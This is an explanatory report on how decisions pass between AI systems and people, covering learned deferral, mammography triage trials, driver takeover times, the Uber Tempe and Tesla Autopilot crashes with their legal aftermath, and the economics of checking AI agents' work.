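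### From a confidence threshold to learned deferral

Under the simplest rule, the system sends a case to a person when its confidence is below a threshold. Suppose the bank's system estimates each applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank sets the threshold at 80 percent. The system then approves applicants whose chance is above 80 percent, refuses those below 20 percent, and sends everyone in between to the loan officer.

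This rule doesn't account for how good the officer is at the cases in between. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on melanomas without pigment. A threshold would send those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues proposed training the model to take the person's strengths and weaknesses into account, which they called learning to defer.

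Mozannar and Sontag derived the rule that makes the fewest errors, and a charge for the person's time fits into it easily. For a case x, let m(x) be the chance that the system's best answer is right, h(x) the chance that the person is right, and c(x) the cost of the person's time. The system should pass the case on if

h(x) − c(x) > m(x)

The cost c is the cost of the officer's time on a file, divided by the cost of a mistake. If a mistake costs the bank $500 and the officer's time costs $25, then c is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A confidence threshold is the special case in which h − c is the same for every file.

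The two rules differ on two of the following three applications.

| Application | System right | Officer right | Officer, less cost of time | 80 percent threshold | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 70% | 90% | 85% | Officer decides | Officer decides |
| Income from abroad | 65% | 60% | 55% | Officer decides | System decides |
| Seasonal business | 85% | 95% | 90% | System decides | Officer decides |

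With 100 applications of each kind, the officer reads 200 files under either rule. On average, 90 + 60 + 85 = 235 decisions are right under the threshold and 90 + 65 + 95 = 250 under learned deferral. Moving the threshold would not close the gap, because it would have to be above 85 percent to send the seasonal businesses to the officer and no higher than 65 percent to leave the foreign incomes to the AI.

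Madras and colleagues tested the idea on records of criminal defendants. One model predicted who would reoffend, and a second model stood in for the human decision-maker. The second model also received information that no judge has, namely whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which gives away the answer in some cases. In one test, the researchers reversed 30 percent of the second model's decisions on younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. A model that had learned to defer sent it more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best versions achieved synergy, beating both the first model and the simulated decision-maker, but no person took part in the test.

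Mozannar and Sontag's main contribution was a way to train such a system with a guarantee. Their model treats "pass it on" as one more possible answer and divides 100 percent among all the answers. For each training case it is penalised by

−log(share on the true answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log(share on "pass it on")

Training always rewards the true answer, and it also rewards passing the case on if the person was right. Suppose that 70 percent of applicants with a short credit history repay, and that the officer is right about 90 percent of these applicants. With enough data, the model's shares settle at 0.7 ÷ 1.9 = 37 percent for "repays", 0.3 ÷ 1.9 = 16 percent for "defaults" and 0.9 ÷ 1.9 = 47 percent for "pass it on". The option with the largest share is the right choice if the officer's time is free. Madras and colleagues' training method lacked this guarantee,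 and when Mozannar and Sontag adapted it for an image task, the model learned never to pass a case on.

A bank could instead train one model to judge applications and another to predict when the officer is right, then compare their outputs. This also leads to the best rule if data are plentiful. When data are scarce, some of the first model's training is wasted on cases that the officer would handle anyway. Mozannar and Sontag compared the two approaches on photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five categories and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, their joint method was right 70 percent of the time and the separate models 62 percent. With the full training set, the joint method's advantage averaged about one percentage point across simulated experts of varying skill.

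When an AI decides which cases go to a person, the combined decisions can be accurate but unfair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 23 percentage points for the classifier alone and 3 for a simulated expert who was equally accurate on both groups. When separate models decided which tweets went to that expert, the gap rose to 45 points. Mozannar and Sontag's own method did not produce a significantly smaller gap.

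### Narrowing the options

An AI system can also hand over part of a decision by ruling out some answers and letting the person choose among the rest. Suppose the officer has to give each applicant one of five risk grades. The system might leave only B and C for one applicant, and B, C and D for another whose grade is less certain. Researchers call the remaining options a prediction set.

A method called conformal prediction controls how often the set omits the right answer. The designer takes past cases with known answers and uses the scores the model gave the right answers to find the cut-off that would have kept the right answer in, say, 95 percent of those cases. For a new case, the system keeps every option that scores above the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, the set will contain the right answer about 95 percent of the time. The guarantee is an average over all applicants,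 so the sets could still omit the right grade much more often for one group.

*Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes a system that forces the person to choose from the set. A smaller set makes the choice easier but omits the right answer more often, and then the person must be wrong. The system searches for the cut-off that should improve people's accuracy most. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), the choice is restricted because people who may go outside the set have to work out when to trust it. People often misjudge this with ordinary advice. The restriction also means that an officer who has phoned the employer and knows that the right grade is A cannot choose A if the set omits it.

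Narrowing the options helps little when the remaining choice is hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people and AI on nine sets of questions and found the AI 19 percentage points more accurate on average. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, people who saw its top two answers were right 38.3 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 37.7 percent of the time. Those questions made up about an eighth of the test, so the gain hardly changes the overall score.

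### What the rule has to know about the person

Learned deferral needs a record of the person's decisions on cases where the right answer later became known, and for most individuals that record is short. If an officer has judged 40 applications with foreign income and got 30 right, the officer's true accuracy on such files could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 86 percent. If the system is right on 70 percent of these files, the record is too short to show whether it should pass them to the officer.

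Madras and colleagues suggest pooling the records of many decision-makers, which works to the extent that they make similar mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of 55,000 photographs, so they trained a model on those to predict when an average annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the rest. The combined system was right on 96.3 percent of new images, compared with 95.2 percent for the simulated annotator.

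The officer's skills can also change. Suppose the officer takes a course on foreign payslips and becomes good at the files the rule now keeps from them. Because the officer no longer sees such files, the system gets no new evidence of the improvement. To keep the record current, the bank would have to send the officer a few of these files at random and accept some extra mistakes. A new officer has no record at all. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended deferral to several experts and to populations of experts, which could give the system a starting point for someone it has not worked with before.

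If the rule passes on 60 files a day and the officer can read only 40, the bank should pass on the 40 where the officer's advantage over the system is largest. This is the same as raising c, the price of the officer's time, until the rule passes on only 40 files. In the three-case example, an officer with time for one file should get the one with the short credit history, where the advantage is 20 points. If the bank instead shortened the queue by lowering its confidence threshold, it would send the file with the foreign income, the only one of the three on which the officer does worse than the system.

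Deferral also changes the person's work. In the photograph experiment, the system kept 52 percent of the images and got 99.2 percent of them right. The reported figures imply that the annotator was right on about 93 percent of the images passed on, compared with 95 percent of all images. This drop came entirely from which images were left. A real person might also get worse, by losing practice on ordinary cases or vigilance for rare ones, but a simulation based on labels from the full mix of images would not show that.

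### Mammography screening

The main field test of AI triage is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings, and The Hospitalist reports that it did this on scans scored 8 or higher.

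*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90 percent of the scans went to a single reader. A hundred women therefore needed about 110 readings instead of 200, which fits the 44 percent reduction in reading work that the trial found. Screening also detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262 in the other group, according to Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening*.

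In the final analysis, the researchers checked whether the single readings had led to more missed cancers. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided to call AI support non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The result met that standard, since the top of the interval is an 18 percent increase. The interval also includes a ratio of 1, so the true rates could be equal.

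AI-supported screening found 80.5 percent of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, and standard screening found 73.8 percent. About two-thirds of this gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). If most of the 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen much further. The next screening round would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out.

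MASAI shows that the workflow with AI is better than the one without it, because it detected more cancers with much less reading and about the same number of interval cancers or fewer. The trial does not show synergy. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the software might have done as well by itself, or better, or much worse. The trial also introduced the triage and the marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The AI determined how many radiologists read each scan, which was always at least one, but it did not decide any case.

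Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did measure AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95 percent interval 0.93 to 1.04), and AI with one radiologist detected 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). AI with one radiologist may detect more cancers than AI alone, but a test of synergy would also need the results of one radiologist working alone.

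Germany's PRAIM study tested a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read every scan. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 461,818 women, 260,739 of them in the AI group. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious that the software rated among the most suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted a second look. The radiologist therefore formed a view before getting the advice, as in the cognitive forcing experiments. The alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, and 204 of those women were found to have cancer.

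After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. Slightly fewer women screened with AI were recalled for further tests. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so overdiagnosis is again a concern.

The adjustment matters because PRAIM was observational. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, and they could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read the tagged scans with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This put more cancers in the comparison group. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported difference comes from the correction. Eisemann and colleagues had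 to change their planned analysis to correct for this. They gave most weight to radiologists who often read scans both with and without the AI software. Several alternative methods gave similar results, but a randomised trial would not have needed the correction.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, recalls 15 percent lower and the number of readings 57 percent lower. Reading time would have fallen by less than the number of readings, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on the others. Tagged scans made up 59 percent of the AI group's total but took about 46 percent of its reading time. The calculation assumes that radiologists who see only the harder scans would read them as well as before.

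A Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), has since tested this kind of automation prospectively. Scans from 31,301 women went through both standard double reading and a procedure in which the AI cleared low-risk scans alone and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 64 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it recalled 15 percent more women and failed the trial's test of non-inferiority on recalls. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed stable with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of X-ray.

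Because standard reading continued alongside, radiologists still looked at the scans that the AI had cleared. This protected the women in the trial and revealed cancers that the AI had missed. It also means the trial did not test a screening service in which no radiologist reads those scans. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the researchers called for further work on the legal and safety questions this raises.

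### Who decides a case that no person sees

When a system clears a scan or refuses a loan without human review, whoever set the threshold made the decision. Suppose that each year 500 of a bank's applicants have between a 20 and a 30 percent chance of repaying, and a manager raises the threshold for automatic refusal from 20 to 30 percent. The system now refuses all 500 without anyone opening their files, so the loan officer has no part in these refusals. If the system's estimates are accurate, about 125 of the applicants would have repaid. The manager can know that number in advance, but not which applicants they are.

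People who set thresholds often start from how much work they want to remove. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation whose designers chose a cut-off in advance to exclude about half of all scans. In PRAIM, the thresholds were calibrated on earlier German scans to tag about 60 percent as normal. Choosing a workload target also means accepting some number of missed cancers, even if nobody states that number.

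Learned deferral has no single visible cutoff, but someone still chose the price of the officer's time and the cost of each kind of mistake. In the loan example, raising the price of the officer's time from $25 to $50 would put the system and the officer both at 85 percent for seasonal businesses, so there would no longer be a reason to pass them on to the officer.

Responsibility for a threshold can also be spread among several parties. A company may calibrate it and a hospital accept it, and a later software update may change its effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program on the same Norwegian screening data. The older version gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under MASAI's rule, the update would send more of these cancers to two radiologists.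 That is an improvement, but it would change who gets a second reader even if nobody at the hospital had adjusted the threshold.

Whoever sets the threshold for sending cases to a person needs to know how often the AI wrongly clears one. Radiologists in PRAIM's AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans the AI had tagged as normal, about one in 7,700, but only because they were still reading those scans. A screening service that stopped reading them would have to wait for missed cancers to cause symptoms or show up at a later round. Its radiologists could check a random sample instead, but at that rate they would find only one or two cancers in 10,000 cleared scans.

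## Control passes back to a person during a task

In a takeover, the person steps in while the task is still running. Suppose the bank's system is interviewing an applicant online and has already quoted a rate when the applicant mentions having just lost a job. The system has no procedure for this, so it alerts the loan officer. The officer has to notice the alert, read through the conversation to understand what the system has asked and promised, choose a reply and send it. The applicant can wait a few minutes for that, but a driver taking over a car at 70 miles per hour has to go through the same steps while the car travels about 31 metres closer to the danger every second.

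This sequence also depends on the system detecting its own limit. An automated car can detect that its mapped route is ending or that a sensor has failed. If it mistakes a pedestrian for something else, it may give no alert, leaving the person to notice the mistake unaided. The engineering body SAE International includes this difference in its levels of driving automation, which are separate from Sheridan and Verplank's ten. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the car monitors the road and prompts the driver to take over when necessary, so the driver may do other things until then.

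### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. They measured takeover time from the alert, or from the event on the road if there was no alert, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times reported for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

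The next table shows how much the average changed when researchers varied one condition within a study. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing nothing else* | +1.19 |
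| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 |
| Looking at a hands-free task, such as a mounted screen | +0.29 |
| An alert, compared with none | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| Alert by sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only* | −1.41 |

Drivers who have longer to take over use some of the extra time to check their mirrors and adjust their position, so the first row does not mean that extra time is harmful. Some of the studies found that drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

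Another review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, also found that alerts help drivers take over faster, but it associated heavier traffic with shorter takeover times. The two reviews may differ because traffic gives drivers more to check but can also make a situation more urgent, and drivers respond faster in urgent situations.

These averages probably make drivers look faster than they are in some ways. They leave out people who never responded, and many participants took over several times in one session, whereas the owner of a reliable car might go months without a request. On the other hand, people in a simulator may respond more slowly because they are in no danger. Zhang and colleagues also point out that crashes depend on the slowest responses, so a car that allowed only the average takeover time would not give many drivers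 enough time.

A driver can also take back the wheel before understanding the traffic around them. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. The participants then reconstructed the positions of the other cars and their speeds relative to the participant's own car. Their accuracy on position levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who starts steering after 2.7 seconds may therefore have seen a car in the next lane without knowing whether it is catching up.

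### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why handing control back to a person goes badly. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, including the emergencies that the designers could not plan for.

Between emergencies, the operator has to monitor the system, which people do badly. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Monitoring is also hard because the operator has to judge whether an automatic controller is working properly, when the company installed it because it does the work better than the operator.

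When the operator has to step in, lack of practice makes it harder. Manual skills become less steady without use, and people recall knowledge more slowly if they seldom need it. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators at some plants came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took charge, but operators don't have that time in an emergency.

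Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the least practice. Bainbridge also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned their skills by running it manually, and that their successors would not have. Her suggestions included letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. The bank could similarly have its officer conduct a few interviews a week from start to finish.

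### Whether using AI erodes professional skill

The best-known recent test comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations before and 22.4 percent after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

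Bainbridge's argument predicts a drop like this, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the marks they had grown used to, which would harm patients just as much but might be easier to reverse.

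*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers, most of them junior, completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half were given an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but they chose for themselves how to use it, so the difference in scores may have other causes.

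The experiment is better evidence about cause than the colonoscopy study, but it covers a single session and shows weaker learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. It is most relevant to Bainbridge's worry about successors, because a junior developer who never learns the library will have trouble recognising when the AI has misused it.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Most of these problems occurred together in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, when a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. At the wheel of the modified Volvo was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle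 Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
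| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

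The system detected Herzberg early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the system detected an emergency, it held back for that second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, which was below what the brakes could deliver, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The alert in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less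 than four metres away. The fastest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' analysis was more than three times as long as that.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the Volvo's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

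The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console where she had put the phone. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is enough time for someone already watching with hands near the wheel. But Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so the operator would have spent some of those seconds waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself.

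Uber had made such inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The operator had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. A camera recorded her face, but supervisors rarely reviewed these videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's gaze in real time, left the Volvo's safety systems on and removed the one-second delay.

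The operator faced criminal charges, but Uber did not. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who was deciding whether to charge Uber, found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury in Maricopa County charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The Uber safety driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But Uber had chosen to have no other safeguard in case she didn't. The criminal cases addressed what she did during the trip and resulted in no penalty for Uber's earlier decisions.

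### Benavides v. Tesla

In a civil case, a jury can divide fault between the driver and the manufacturer. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road. While he was reaching down for his dropped phone, the car ran a stop sign at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, who was killed, and Dillon Angulo, who was badly injured.

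The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) summarizes pretrial evidence that gives both sides good arguments. McGee had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit, and about a minute before the crash the car displayed a warning that its cruise control would not brake. He accepted that reacting to stop signs was his job. The parties also agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

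The evidence against Tesla showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but neither braked nor sounded an alarm. About 1.65 seconds before the impact, Autopilot switched itself off and displayed a visual alert, which was little use to McGee because he was looking at the floor. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. In three months McGee had accumulated 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on.

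Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to end the case before trial. She dismissed two of the four claims but let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. As Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, she held that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

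In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The Express Tribune (2025) noted that McGee was not a defendant and would not pay his share under the verdict. Tesla owed almost $243 million, more than the victims' total losses, because punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and are not divided by share of fault.

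A jury had cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver in that case had been drinking, and Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. That difference may matter to juries, because someone standing beside a parked car, unlike a driver who ignores warnings, has not accepted any of the risk. *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), also from Marquette, interprets the verdict as a warning that blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries.

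Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case was still pending in a federal appeals court in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing partly that it would force carmakers to adopt non-standard features, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

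### A legal rule for the moment of transfer

The Benavides jury divided responsibility more than six years after the crash, so neither McGee nor Tesla could have known the percentages in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides responsibility beforehand. It applies to cars the government has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally without a person monitoring them. The person in the driving seat is then a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself but keeps other duties, such as making sure it is insured.

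When the person needs to take over driving, the car issues a "transition demand", which starts a transition period. The person's immunity lasts until that period ends or they take control, whichever comes first. After that, they are liable as an ordinary driver. Under the 2024 Act, the authorisation rules must ensure that the period is long enough for the person to prepare and take over, and that the car can deal safely with someone who fails to respond. A company is responsible to the regulator for how the car drives. If a self-driving car injures someone, a 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government has planned to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

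Under this rule, the user-in-charge stays immune if the car misreads the road and issues no demand. The company bears the risk of these failures, which are the ones people are worst at catching. But the rule would not have covered the cars in Tempe or Key Largo, because both needed constant supervision. A British driver using a Level 2 system remains responsible throughout, even if the system has not needed help for a long time. The law is therefore clearest about cars that do not need a watching driver, and it gives the least relief to people doing the monitoring job Bainbridge described.

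Whether the moment of transfer suits human abilities depends on the length of the transition period. United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping systems require the car to wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before it starts an emergency stop for an unresponsive driver, except in urgent cases. Zhang and colleagues summarise one earlier review in which researchers judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another in which ten seconds was judged adequate. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time and about long enough to learn where the other cars are, but it may not be long enough to judge their speeds. Someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds becomes the driver again at that point, with seven seconds less to understand the road than the rule allows.

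A longer transition period would help only when the car can predict when it will reach its limit. A car can warn the driver well before its mapped route ends, but it may have much less time before it reaches an obstacle. The long-range radar on Uber's car reached 180 metres, which a car at 70 mph covers in less than six seconds. If an obstacle appears at that distance, a ten-second transition is too long, and the car has to brake or steer around the obstacle by itself.

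## A person hands over a whole task and checks the result

Under delegation, a person may see none of the work until it is finished, whereas a driver who supervises an automated car can watch the road. Suppose the loan officer assigns an AI agent to write a credit report and draft a letter to the applicant. An AI agent is a system that can search records, run calculations and send messages by itself. The officer first specifies the task, for example by saying which debts to include and how to treat seasonal income. The bank then grants permissions, which might let the agent read the applicant's file but not send mail. While it works, the agent may prompt the officer to approve particular steps, such as requesting a record from a credit bureau. At the end, the officer reviews the report and the letter, then signs, corrects or rejects them.

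### When checking is worth the time

Delegating a task pays if the time to specify and check it, plus the expected cost of the errors that slip through, is less than the cost of doing the work oneself. People make errors too, so the comparison should include theirs:

s + c + e(1 − d)L < t + hL

Here s is the cost of specifying the task, c the cost of checking the result and t the cost of doing the work. The agent makes a serious error with probability e, the check catches it with probability d, and each error it misses costs L. A person working alone makes a serious error with probability h.

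Suppose the officer's time costs $1 a minute, and writing a report takes the officer an hour and produces a serious error 2 percent of the time. Specifying the task for the agent takes five minutes. A skim of the agent's report takes another five and catches 20 percent of serious errors, while a careful check takes 20 minutes and catches 80 percent. The table gives the average cost per report, ignoring the time to fix errors the officer finds.

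| | Agent errs on 10%, error costs $500 | Agent errs on 2%, error costs $500 | Agent errs on 2%, error costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer writes the report | $70 | $70 | $160 |
| Agent writes it, nobody checks | $55 | $15 | $105 |
| Agent writes it, officer skims | $50 | $18 | $90 |
| Agent writes it, officer checks carefully | $35 | $27 | $45 |

Checking the report costs less than accepting it unread when c is less than e × d × L. With the less accurate agent, a careful check costs $20 and prevents $40 of losses. With the more accurate agent, the same check prevents only $8 of losses, so the bank would save money by skipping it. If each error costs $5,000, however, the check prevents $80 of losses and is worth doing.

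Delegation saves no time if a proper check takes as long as the work. Adding up the applicant's debts again is quick, but finding a debt the agent left out may require the search the officer wanted to avoid. The bank also has to estimate e and d. It could have officers redo a sample of reports from scratch to see how often the agent errs, and plant errors in other reports to see how many the officers catch.

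The bank can delegate only part of the job. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes work by Neil Thompson, Martin Fleming and others that treats automation as a range from none to full. The officer might give the agent the debt search and keep the income assessment, which is harder to check afterwards.

### Skill at working with a language model

People who are good at a task are not always good at doing it with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people in ChatBench, the experiment that Kong and colleagues also used. Participants who worked with GPT-4o or Llama still gave the final answers themselves, so they did not fully delegate the task, but they had to explain a problem to the AI and judge its reply.

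In the statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on the question's difficulty and the person's ability. Each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. People working alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. The model estimates that Llama raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24.

People's ability alone and their ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, so the people who did best alone were often not the ones who did best with AI. But participants answered only about three questions alone on average, which makes solo ability hard to measure. Among those who answered six alone, the correlation was 0.64. The two abilities may therefore overlap much more than the 0.34 correlation suggests, though they still seem to be distinct, since a model with two abilities fitted the data clearly better than a model with one.

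People also differed less in ability when they worked with AI, with a variance 59 percent smaller than without it. If one person's greater solo ability makes their odds of a right answer 2.7 times another's when both work alone, their odds are only about 1.6 times as high when both work with AI.

To find out what good collaborators do differently, Riedl and Weidmann had language models score participants' prompts for signs that they had considered what the AI knew and adapted their requests to it. An officer doing this might attach the employer's letter because the agent has no other way to learn that the applicant's job is seasonal. Higher scores predicted better results with AI, but did not clearly predict better results when people worked alone. When the same person's score rose from one question to the next, the AI's responses also tended to improve. This does not prove that thinking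 about the AI's knowledge caused the improvement, because the scores come from the prompts themselves, and a clear prompt may get a better response whatever the person was thinking.

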